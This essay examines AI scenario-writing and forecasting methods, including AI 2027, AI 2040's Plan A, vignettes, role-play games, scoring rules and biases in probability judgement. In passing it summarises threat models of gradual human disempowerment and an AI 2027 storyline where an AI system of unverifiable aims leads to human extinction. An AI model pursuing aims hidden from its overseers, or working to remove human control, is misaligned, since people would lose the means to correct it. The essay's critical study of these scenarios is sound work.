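*The second opinion.* The letter lists three invoices that the system classified as private spending. Ana shows an officer that one of them was for an oven, and he cancels that part of the bill. The office still employs several hundred officers like him, and the finance ministry questions the need for them every year.

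*The polite machine.* Ana gets the same clear letter, and a second program corrects the mistake about the oven in four seconds. She also thinks the rule on storing flour at home is unfair to small bakers. When she says so, the program explains, correctly, that the rule applies to her. Hundreds of bakers have made the same complaint to the program, but no official has heard it.

An officer hears Ana's appeal, but the system can show him only a score. He has twelve minutes per case, and the system's record is better than his, so he signs off on its decision. He has overturned two decisions this year and had to write a report on each.

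Ana's AI negotiates with the tax office's AI overnight, and they settle her tax at €2,600. She is pleased. The office's revenue is up and complaints are down, but nobody there could say how much tax a baker is supposed to pay.

The planners can now test a policy against each future, such as having staff assess every hundredth return from scratch, without seeing the system's answer. In the first future, this costs money and adds little. In the second, it keeps a group of people who know the rules well enough to notice the problem with the flour. In the third, officers learn where the system goes wrong, which gives them grounds for refusing to sign. In the fourth, the checks would show how far the settlements had drifted from the law, but no court would make the office act on this. The policy therefore looks worth having, but it won't be enough if the fourth future comes about.

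Readers can also use the stories to decide what to watch in the meantime. If officers overturn fewer decisions each year, or the office stops training new assessors, the country is moving toward the third future. The first court ruling on a taxpayer's demand to see a human being would show which column the country is in.

The weakness of the matrix for this subject is that it treats the four futures as alternatives, when gradual disempowerment might be a slow move from one to another. The office could start in the first future and move into the third as the systems get more complicated. If a court then noticed that officers sign nearly everything and ruled that the hearing is an empty formality, the office would be in the fourth. None of the four stories describes these changes, because each is set in a single year. Describing them would take a story that covers the years in between.

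### One period at a time

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of a much faster catastrophe than gradual disempowerment. They work with the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. They drew on trends in computing power and AI capabilities, their own earlier forecasts, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow and wrote the next, continuing this way to the end. They then discarded the whole scenario and repeated the process.

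The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but take over more and more of its research. By 2027 its Agent-4 has made that research fifty times faster, and the company can't tell whether the system shares its aims. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. In one ending OpenBrain continues and humanity dies out. In the other it slows down, and people survive but a very small group holds most of the power. The team wrote the first ending without aiming for it, then tried to write a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

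When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games. Kokotajlo described one to Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*. A player suggested using the superhuman AI to build a working lie detector. That made an arms treaty much easier, since each side could ask the other's cabinet every day whether anyone was cheating. But the president in the game also used it to test his own officials' loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a counter-coup followed. Nobody knows whether such a device is possible, but the game shows what this method does well, because an expert on treaties and an expert on coups, working separately, might never have connected the two.

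Writing a scenario one year at a time can have the same effect as a game. When Kokotajlo wrote one this way in 2021, he had to ask what would happen once millions of people were talking to chatbots. He realised that people would ask the chatbots for their opinions and feelings, that companies would train the chatbots to give bland answers, and that customers would then complain that the chatbots were boring. He says he wouldn't have thought of this otherwise.

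A less obvious weakness of the method is that readers can't tell from the story alone which details came from months of modelling and which were guesses. The team had detailed models of computing power. For politics, Kokotajlo says, they asked people in Washington, got no clear answer and picked their best guess. So J. D. Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, although the writers aren't confident that he will even run.

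Scenarios written year by year can describe gradual disempowerment as well as sudden catastrophes. Laine's "A History of the Future" takes this form and ends with people who are comfortable but have no leverage. Kokotajlo names it as the sort of scenario he would like to see more of.

### Cheaper methods

*AI 2027* took five people more than half a year, but most scenarios take much less work. In 2021 the research group AI Impacts started collecting short "future histories", and its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) sets out a simple way to write them. Someone with an abstract view about AI writes a draft, asks others whether it is realistic, then revises it and asks again until few objections remain. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, gives examples of useful objections. A reader might ask why and how twenty nations in the story promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI, or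 object that the American government would have stepped in by now.

Writing and reviewing these scenarios is a way to check that a view has at least one believable version, and AI Impacts wants this check for safe futures as well as for extinction. But the result depends heavily on who reads the drafts. If all the reviewers think competition is irresistible, they will soon run out of objections to a story like Critch's.

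Kokotajlo has since run a version that takes an afternoon. People write for three hours, then tape their stories to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest. Two people who disagree about AI can then look for the year in which their stories first differ. If they agree about everything until 2029, they have a much narrower question to argue about. Because both stories have dates, they can also check later whose was closer.

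In a role-play, the participants create the story together as they play, so no single person chooses the sequence of events. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules a year later. Its players act as governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. The organisers supply the roles and the rules about what technology is possible. The players decide what to research and whom to threaten or help, and the facilitators work out the results.

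Role-playing games are most useful for finding out what opponents might do. An author who writes both sides of a negotiation can have the Chinese delegation accept whatever the plot needs, but a person playing China has reasons to refuse. But players lose nothing themselves if their country loses, and a game about a race will mostly produce races. RAND, where Kahn started, still runs exercises like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) reports on a series built around a robot insurgency.

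Nearly everyone mentioned so far works at a think-tank, an AI company or a university. The communication researchers Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked a wider group, including ordinary news readers, to write short scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news. The participants needed only a brief introduction to the technology and a prompt. The researchers then sorted the stories by the harms and remedies in them and compared what different groups expected. The results show what people worry about, including some harms that specialists might overlook. They can't show how likely any of those harms is, because many people may have picked up the same fear from the same newspapers.

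Kieslich, Diakopoulos and another colleague have since had GPT-4 write such stories, once with a proposed policy in place and once without, and asked people to judge the harm in each. This is a quick way to compare policies, but it gives up much of what the citizens contributed, since the stories no longer come from people who would live with the result. That seems a real loss for studying gradual disempowerment, because a benefits clerk or a claimant may notice long before a forecaster does that appeals have stopped working.

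### Starting from the ending you want

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, which calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything) would arrive in 2030 without intervention, and the plan delays it to 2040.

*Plan A* makes the very generous assumption that the United States makes only good decisions. Every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it stands to gain. Scott Alexander, who helped with the text, explains these assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The task is to find a series of American decisions that still ends well.

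*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's, and all new training stops for a time. From 2030 research resumes under four principles: go slowly enough to be safe, publish nearly all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. In 2035 governments pause AI at the level of top human experts and use it to work on alignment. In 2040 they begin moving carefully to superintelligence.

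The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Their individual estimates for it range from 3 to 15 per cent in the comparison Hamamoto reports, and they think a race at nearly full speed is more likely, at 25 to 50 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, give a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it".

This method is best at exposing missing preparations. The team wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to a pause before AI can outperform human programmers. Then they noticed that neither country would be able to check whether the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their advice about what governments should do now.

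Plan A has a happy ending that closely resembles what people worried about gradual disempowerment fear. By the late 2030s fewer than one American in five has a job. People live on a dividend that the state pays from fees on computing power and robots, so the state no longer depends on their work. By 2040 they have handed so much to AI systems that they couldn't shut them all down if they wanted to. Plan A defends this outcome on the grounds that by then the systems are aligned to values anyone can inspect, and power over them is widely spread. Humans still decide ordinary policy. But the happy ending depends on getting alignment right the first time, because people will have given up the means of correcting a failure that nobody noticed.

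Plan A assumes that one government is wise, which limits what the plan can show. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a largely admiring critique, identifies the weakest link as conduct rather than technology. The story can identify wise decisions, but it offers little help with getting a government to make them.

### Trying a policy against a story

The AI Futures Project calls the method behind Plan A "scenario scrutiny". *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes this as trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. Unlike traditional scenario planning, which compares many futures, it tests a single plan. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their interests.

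Many proposals fail when someone tries to work them into a detailed story. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AI may find they have no idea who would vote on what. Retraining helped with earlier machines, but if AI can do all office work, anyone proposing it now has to explain which jobs the retrained people would get and how long it would take before AI and robots could do those too. "Beat China" leaves out what the winner would do with a one-year lead.

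The same questions are hard to answer for some of the remedies in the gradual stories. One such remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. An essay on universal income could easily stop at the first year, when people get their money, but a scenario might continue to a budget crisis a few years later, when the government wants to cut the payments. Hardly anyone still has a job to strike from, so the writer has to invent something that protects the payments, perhaps a constitutional right or shares that people own outright, and then explain why a government with automated police would respect it.

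Being able to write the story doesn't show that the policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to require but isn't by itself a reason to award the contract. Some good policies will also look useless in a given story. Making AI companies liable for damage doesn't stop the race in *AI 2027*, but it might help a great deal if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The test is fairest to plans that claim to solve the whole problem.

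The group acknowledges several other drawbacks. Readers get stuck on details that don't matter, busy officials want a list rather than a long story, and writers may grow attached to one future and prepare only for that. Imagining an event in detail also makes it feel more likely.

### Fictional evidence

That last concession is close to an older and more hostile argument. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay on the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. He had noticed that people discussing AI kept bringing up films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, almost as if they were historical cases. But writers choose a film's events to make a good film, so the events aren't a sample of anything. Nearly everyone will agree with this if asked, and then go on to discuss how similar the real future will be to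 *The Terminator*, so the discussion still starts from the film.

Hammer Co. is open to the same objection. Research can make the problem worse, because people who know to distrust Hollywood may be less skeptical of a scenario with footnotes and graphs.

Kokotajlo replies that intention matters. Most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team tried to work out what would happen, and Alexander made the text more engaging without changing the events to suit the drama. This distinction is fair and removes one source of error, but a sincere guess can still be wrong, and a story has to be readable whatever its author intended. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects Plan A to err as most science fiction does, by describing a world that is easier for humans to understand than the real one will be. This bias is particularly bad for stories about gradual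 disempowerment. In Christiano's and Critch's versions, people lose their ability to understand what is going on, among other things, and a faithful account of such a world might be close to unreadable.

I think a more convincing reply is that a story can provide an argument even though it can't provide evidence. The lie detector came from a game, but anyone can ask whether such a device is feasible and what a president would do with it, and the answers don't depend on the game. Likewise, the plan for a pause had a real gap, even though the pause was imaginary. The story of the tax officer who signs everything isn't evidence that real officers do the same, but it is a reason to count how many decisions they overturn.

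## How does a scenario differ from a forecast?

The story of the tax officer who signs everything would need a probability and resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether it came true, to be a forecast. One such forecast would be "There is a 70 per cent chance that officers will overturn fewer than 2 per cent of appealed decisions in 2036, according to the tax office's annual report." This is much duller than the story of Ana and doesn't show why the outcome would matter.

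### Keeping score

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events chances of 70, 90 and 20 per cent and all three happen, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.64, which average about 0.25. The one bad forecast offsets the two good ones, leaving the forecaster with about the same score as someone who answered 50 per cent every time.

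Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Suppose a colleague says "90 per cent" on a fifth of days and "15 per cent" on the rest, and it rains on 90 per cent and 15 per cent of those days respectively. He is just as well calibrated, but he scores 0.12 because he is better at telling wet days from dry ones.

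Nobody can measure calibration from a single event. If a forecaster gives gradual disempowerment a 10 per cent chance and it happens, her estimate may have been far too low, or this may have been the one time in ten. We would have to judge her on many smaller questions and hope that her skill at those carries over to this one.

A scenario has no such score. In Citrini's memo, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 falls 38 per cent, and investors lose faith in the card networks after a particular Mastercard report. The chance that all of this happens exactly as described is practically zero, but so is the chance of any equally detailed story, including one in which little changes. If events could go three ways at each of ten points, a story describes one of 59,049 possible paths.

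Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that detail makes a scenario less likely to be true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he says that detailed statements still give people a definite hypothesis to work with, even when it is unlikely. Kahn claimed even less for the method. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, quotes him as saying in 1979 that some scenarios reflect the real world and others don't, and that in all of them each event provides a context for the rest.

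It therefore makes more sense to ask how likely futures of the same kind are. Citrini's memo would be just as alarming with unemployment at 9.8 per cent and no mention of Mastercard, but its argument would fail if dismissed workers quickly found equally good jobs. However, "the same kind" can be defined broadly or narrowly. A writer whose story looks improbable can fall back on the claim that AI will cause some sort of economic trouble, and a reader who agrees with that may end up believing in the 38 per cent crash.

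### One chain, several routes

A story can never be more probable than any single event in it, a principle known as the conjunction rule. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. The table shows this calculation for the story of the state that lives on AI profits, using an invented probability of 80 per cent for each step.

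| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paid office work | 80% | 80% |
| Companies use it to replace staff, not just to assist them | 80% | 64% |
| Taxes on AI profits replace most taxes on wages | 80% | 51% |
| The police and the army automate | 80% | 41% |
| The government stops answering to citizens it no longer needs | 80% | 33% |
| Voters fail to reverse this while they still can | 80% | 26% |
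| The loss becomes permanent | 80% | 21% |

Someone who finds every step likely may feel that the whole story is likely, even though on these figures there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one step will not happen. Psychologists have found that people often make this mistake, and rate a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed version of it.

The 21 per cent isn't much use as an estimate, though. With 90 per cent at each step the result is 48 per cent, and with 70 per cent it is 8 per cent. Few people could defend choosing 90 per cent over 70, or the reverse, for a step that depends on how a government will treat citizens it doesn't need.

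The table also covers only one way of losing control. Christiano's officials believe flattering statistics, Critch's companies trade among themselves, Drago and Laine's workers lose their bargaining power, Kasirzadeh's society collapses in a blackout, and Forster's characters forget how to do anything. Suppose each of these five routes has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance of avoiding all five is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 23 per cent that at least one happens. So each story could be very unlikely while the chance of the ending they share is nearly one in four.

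### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make an event look much too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. By Silver's figures he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination.

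*Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which uses this as its main example, allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Silver probably went wrong in the later stages. A candidate who had survived the first four was evidently stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August, so Silver should have given him better chances in the last two. This adjustment is hard to make beforehand, because you have to imagine being surprised four times and then work out what you would believe.

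Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay on fictional evidence, thinks people make two other mistakes with this method. They forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. A sceptic can exploit the second habit by dividing a story into more steps. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent probability to the step in which companies replace their staff. If that step is divided into five smaller decisions and each also gets 80 per cent, the probability of the whole step falls to 33 per cent. To keep it at 80, each decision would need about 96 per cent, which sounds overconfident even though the person's opinion of the whole step hasn't changed.

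Yudkowsky concluded that people should stop using the method. The blogger jefftk disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an egregious example of the fallacy. Jefftk replied that he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, that he could see only one serious route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened. But he thought the method helps people avoid overoptimistic plans, and noted that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage of a sale.

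jefftk's business example is weaker support than it looks, since a company can count thousands of past customers at each stage, and no one has a record of societies that automated their armies. For gradual disempowerment, the steps are probably most useful for finding out where two people disagree. If one of them gives 95 per cent to voters failing to reverse the process and the other gives 30, they know what to discuss, whatever the product comes to.

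Both of the earlier results also change if the events have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that economic competition will be fierce, and that each of the seven steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening if it is and a 65 per cent chance if it isn't. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all seven happen rises from 21 per cent to 37 per cent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

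When several routes lead to the same outcome, a common cause lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. If five routes are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent. But if all five need strong competition, which has a 25 per cent chance, and each then has a separate 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one falls to 17 per cent, even though each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall. If the five could only happen together, it would be 5 per cent. Nearly all the gradual stories rely on competition, so 23 per cent is too high for routes that each have a 5 per cent chance.

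One step in a scenario does not always make the next more likely. Mass layoffs would be evidence of fierce competition, which makes states more likely to automate too. But the layoffs would also frighten voters into demanding restrictions while votes still count.

### The case of *AI 2027*

People disagree about whether *AI 2027* is a forecast, even though it is described as a "research-backed AI scenario forecast". Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their "goal is predictive accuracy", but on the same page they call the story one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. These statements are compatible, because forecasters can try to be as accurate as possible and still expect to be wrong. But many readers took the title to mean that the team expected superhuman AI by 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that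 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The mode is the most likely value, and the median is the point with half the probability on either side. They are the same for a symmetrical bell curve, but the distribution of a technology's possible arrival dates is usually skewed, because it can't arrive before today and might be delayed by decades. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 4 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 16 per cent in 2027, 13 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 8 in 2030. She spreads the other 49 per cent over later years, with no more than 7 per cent for any of them. The mode of her forecast is 2027, and the median is 2030.

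Her mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but she gives the milestone only a 16 per cent chance of arriving that year. She puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent, and the total doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030, which is her median. So she can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think arrival then would be unusually fast. Scott Alexander said something similar when the story came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four out of five possibilities. He also admitted that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that one reason for keeping the date was that changing it would have been annoying.

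The difference between the mode and the median later confused several newspapers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere compared the old mode of 2027 with newer figures that weren't modes. That comparison makes Kokotajlo's estimate seem to have slipped by about three and a half years, when his median slipped by about two and a half. The AI Futures Project concedes that it hadn't published its old medians very prominently.

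Writing a story one period at a time can introduce a similar error, because a scenario built purely by choosing the most likely next event will tend to move too fast. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will give every stage one year and finish in five. But there is only an 8 per cent chance that all five stages take one year, and the most likely total is nine years. *AI 2027* partly avoids this error. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

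The strongest criticism concerned the models behind the date. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the code that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming much faster and more cheaply than a person. One model used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model started with 15-minute tasks in 2025 and assumed that the first doubling of this length would take 4.5 months.

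In one version of the model, to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the weight, each doubling of task length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65 and so on, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029, whatever length it starts from. When a Reddit user cut the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

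Titotal accepted that such a curve might work as a short-term approximation, but found little argument for choosing it. METR had only 11 data points, and a different curve that fitted them about as well gave a task length of a few months by 2030 instead of an infinite one. Titotal objected to combining rough models with science fiction, though not to either alone, because graphs that few readers would check made a gripping story seem more authoritative.

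Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several of the errors, including a widely shared graph that didn't show the model's typical output, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended estimating by judgement, because some factors that clearly matter have no good data yet, and he still considered the model the "least bad" one available. His revised version gave median arrival dates for superhuman coders of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and still gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 per cent that they would arrive by the end of 2027. He argued that even someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model should put that chance above 10 per cent. By July 2025 he had moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

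*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely each graph should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. That is a fair response to some of the complaints about graphs, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the 45-month limit, which follows from the formula however well the curve fits the past. Lifland's best point is that people have to plan for AI somehow, and a flawed estimate with its workings published may be better than a private guess. That justifies publishing the model, but doesn't give readers a reason to trust the year it predicts.

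*AI 2027* includes a forecast that gives probabilities for when certain kinds of AI will arrive. Anyone can score it once they do. Its story of OpenBrain and President Vance has no probability of its own and is better treated as a scenario. Titotal could find mistakes in the forecast only because the team had published its numbers and code.

### "A scenario, not a prediction"

Citrini Research's preface calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction", written to model a possibility others had neglected and to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely and very bad outcomes. That description loosely implies a low probability, but it could mean one chance in five or one in five hundred.

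The label was soon lost. Within a day, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) had the S&P 500 dropping 38 per cent by June 2028, as if the analysts had predicted it, although the article below was more careful. Fortune (2026) called the memo "financial fiction" and then described how Citadel Securities had rebutted it with current economic data, much as one would rebut a forecast. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed some listeners even though the programme occasionally told them it was a drama. (Historians have since questioned how many people really panicked.)

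The day after the memo was published, Alap Shah, one of its authors, said in an interview that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5 per cent over the next 18 months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* This claim is much closer to a forecast than anything in the memo because it has a number and a deadline. But "could" doesn't give a probability, and if employment does fall by 5 per cent, people will still argue about whether AI was the cause.

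Research on climate scenarios helps to explain why the label failed. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, notes that the convention of leaving out probabilities comes from settings such as corporate planning, where a scenario's users help to write it. Shell's executives could ask Wack's team what it thought. A scenario for the general public has readers its writers will never meet, who may never see the qualifications and may use it in ways the writers didn't foresee. Parson also criticises climate teams for calling all their scenarios "plausible" while declining to say even whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of the range than at the ends. Teams already make a judgement about probability when they choose which futures to publish, and they hide that judgement by calling all of them "plausible".

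Careful readers will see from Citrini's disclaimer that the analysts weren't forecasting a crash, so it would be unfair to count the memo as a failed prediction if the S&P 500 is doing well in June 2028. But the disclaimer doesn't say how likely a crash is, which is what an investor most needs to know. A 38 per cent fall takes about 0.4 per cent off a portfolio's expected value if it has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and 7.6 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance. The disclaimer also lets the analysts claim credit if the crash comes and avoid blame by pointing to the preface if it doesn't.

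Even a rough number would have been more informative. Parson argues that stating probabilities makes it easier to publish extreme scenarios, because readers can then see that the writers consider them unlikely. Plan A does this, giving its writers' individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent for their own story. Those figures are guesses, but a reader who thinks the right answer is 1 per cent at least knows that they disagree with the writers.

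## Does working through a scenario improve judgement or distort it?

Citrini's memo doesn't say how likely its crash is, so readers have to estimate the probability themselves, usually after reading the memo. Reading it first may raise their estimate. In experiments since the 1970s, people who imagined an event, or read a story that led up to it, tended to rate it as more likely than people who didn't. Planners have hoped that working through several futures would make people less sure of any one of them, and a few experiments give this some support. Most of the harm appears when people estimate probabilities, and most of the benefit when they decide what to do.

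### Imagining an event

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did, although the exercise gave neither group any new information about voters. Psychologists already knew that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and they attributed this to the causes people think up while explaining it. Carroll suspected a simpler process called the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic* takes the study as evidence that imagining an event is enough by itself to make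 it seem more likely.

Reynolds and fellow psychologists list several studies in which imagining an event made people believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In one, people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and doing so also affected how they behaved later.

The effect can run the other way when the event is hard to picture. In the same group's experiment, students read about an invented disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, imagining them made students think they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought the disease less likely than students who had only read the description. Gradual disempowerment is also hard to picture, but applying these results to it is guesswork, because the experiment was about symptoms.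 A reader who tries and fails to imagine the slow loss of a society's leverage may take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. Hammer Co. makes the loss easy to picture, and may push the same reader's estimate too high.

### Poland, floods and a motive for murder

Professionals make a related mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule the second can't be more probable than the first, but the average estimate was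 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together, and 0.14 per cent for the break alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Adding the story raised the estimate by only a third of a percentage point, but that more than tripled it. The forecasters also gave a probability of 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a parallel study of 245 students, the average estimate was 3.1 per cent for a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than a thousand people, and 2.2 per cent for a flood that deadly anywhere in North America, from any cause.

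Each person saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The story may have led the students who read about the earthquake to guess too high. Or the others may have guessed too low because they forgot that California has earthquakes, in which case the story corrected an oversight. If someone's estimate of the likelihood of gradual disempowerment rises after reading "The Intelligence Curse", it could likewise be because the scenario misled them or because it corrected an oversight.

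Tversky and Kahneman also looked at which details are most persuasive. They told students about Mr P., a meek importer with a smuggling conviction who is under police investigation, and asked them to rank how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that conclusion included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did, even though he could have killed for another reason. In their experience, a motive has this effect if it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted.

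A good scenario writer looks for such details. Citrini's point that software suppliers sell fewer licences when their customers lay people off meets all three conditions. It is insightful, but it will also tend to make the crash seem more likely than it should.

### When the probabilities add up to too much

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found clearer evidence of distortion. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book, in which a range of experts predicted future events over almost 20 years. In one part of the project, experts gave probabilities to a set of possible futures for a country, worked through scenarios for them, and then gave probabilities again. Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more. The effect was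 strongest among the flexible, eclectic thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who were usually the better forecasters.

In an invented example, an expert estimates the chances of three futures for her country in 2045: 50 per cent that citizens keep their influence, 30 per cent that a small elite holds power, and 20 per cent that nobody is in control. She then spends a morning on each future, working out believable causes and characters for it. Afterwards her estimates are 55, 45 and 35 per cent, which add up to 135. She has raised each estimate without lowering the others because she was thinking about one future at a time.

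She can make the numbers consistent again by dividing each by 1.35, which gives about 41, 33 and 26, but this doesn't tell her which of the three increases she had good reason for. She can at least see that something is wrong, whereas someone who reads one story and raises one number has no total to check.

### Does it help to use several?

Planners since Wack have insisted on more than one scenario, and Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, gave a psychological reason. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and they also find detailed stories more believable than they should. If they work through several detailed stories that conflict, the second weakness may counteract the first, because they will find it hard to dismiss any of them.

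Schoemaker's subjects were MBA students who made forecasts about strategic issues of their own choosing, such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave a best guess and a range around it, then widened the range after using scenarios, as he had hoped. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had spent longer thinking about the problem. A wider range is also an improvement only if the first one was too narrow. It is reasonable to assume this of most people, but that doesn't show that the true values fell inside the new ranges as often as they should.

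In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 undergraduates read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or, as a control, none. They then forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago or the population of the world, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made students more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

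The range of values participants thought possible, which Kuhn and Sniezek call subjective uncertainty, varied with the number and type of scenarios. This range can change independently of people's confidence in their best guess. For example, a woman forecasting the share of adults in paid work in 2050 might read two stories and widen her range from 50–65 per cent to 30–65, yet feel surer of her best guess because she now knows more about the subject. So Schoemaker's result and Kuhn and Sniezek's don't strictly contradict each other, although people often cite them as if they did.

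Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) later measured accuracy in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. They gave 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. Some students also got a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those given mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those given strongly worded ones.

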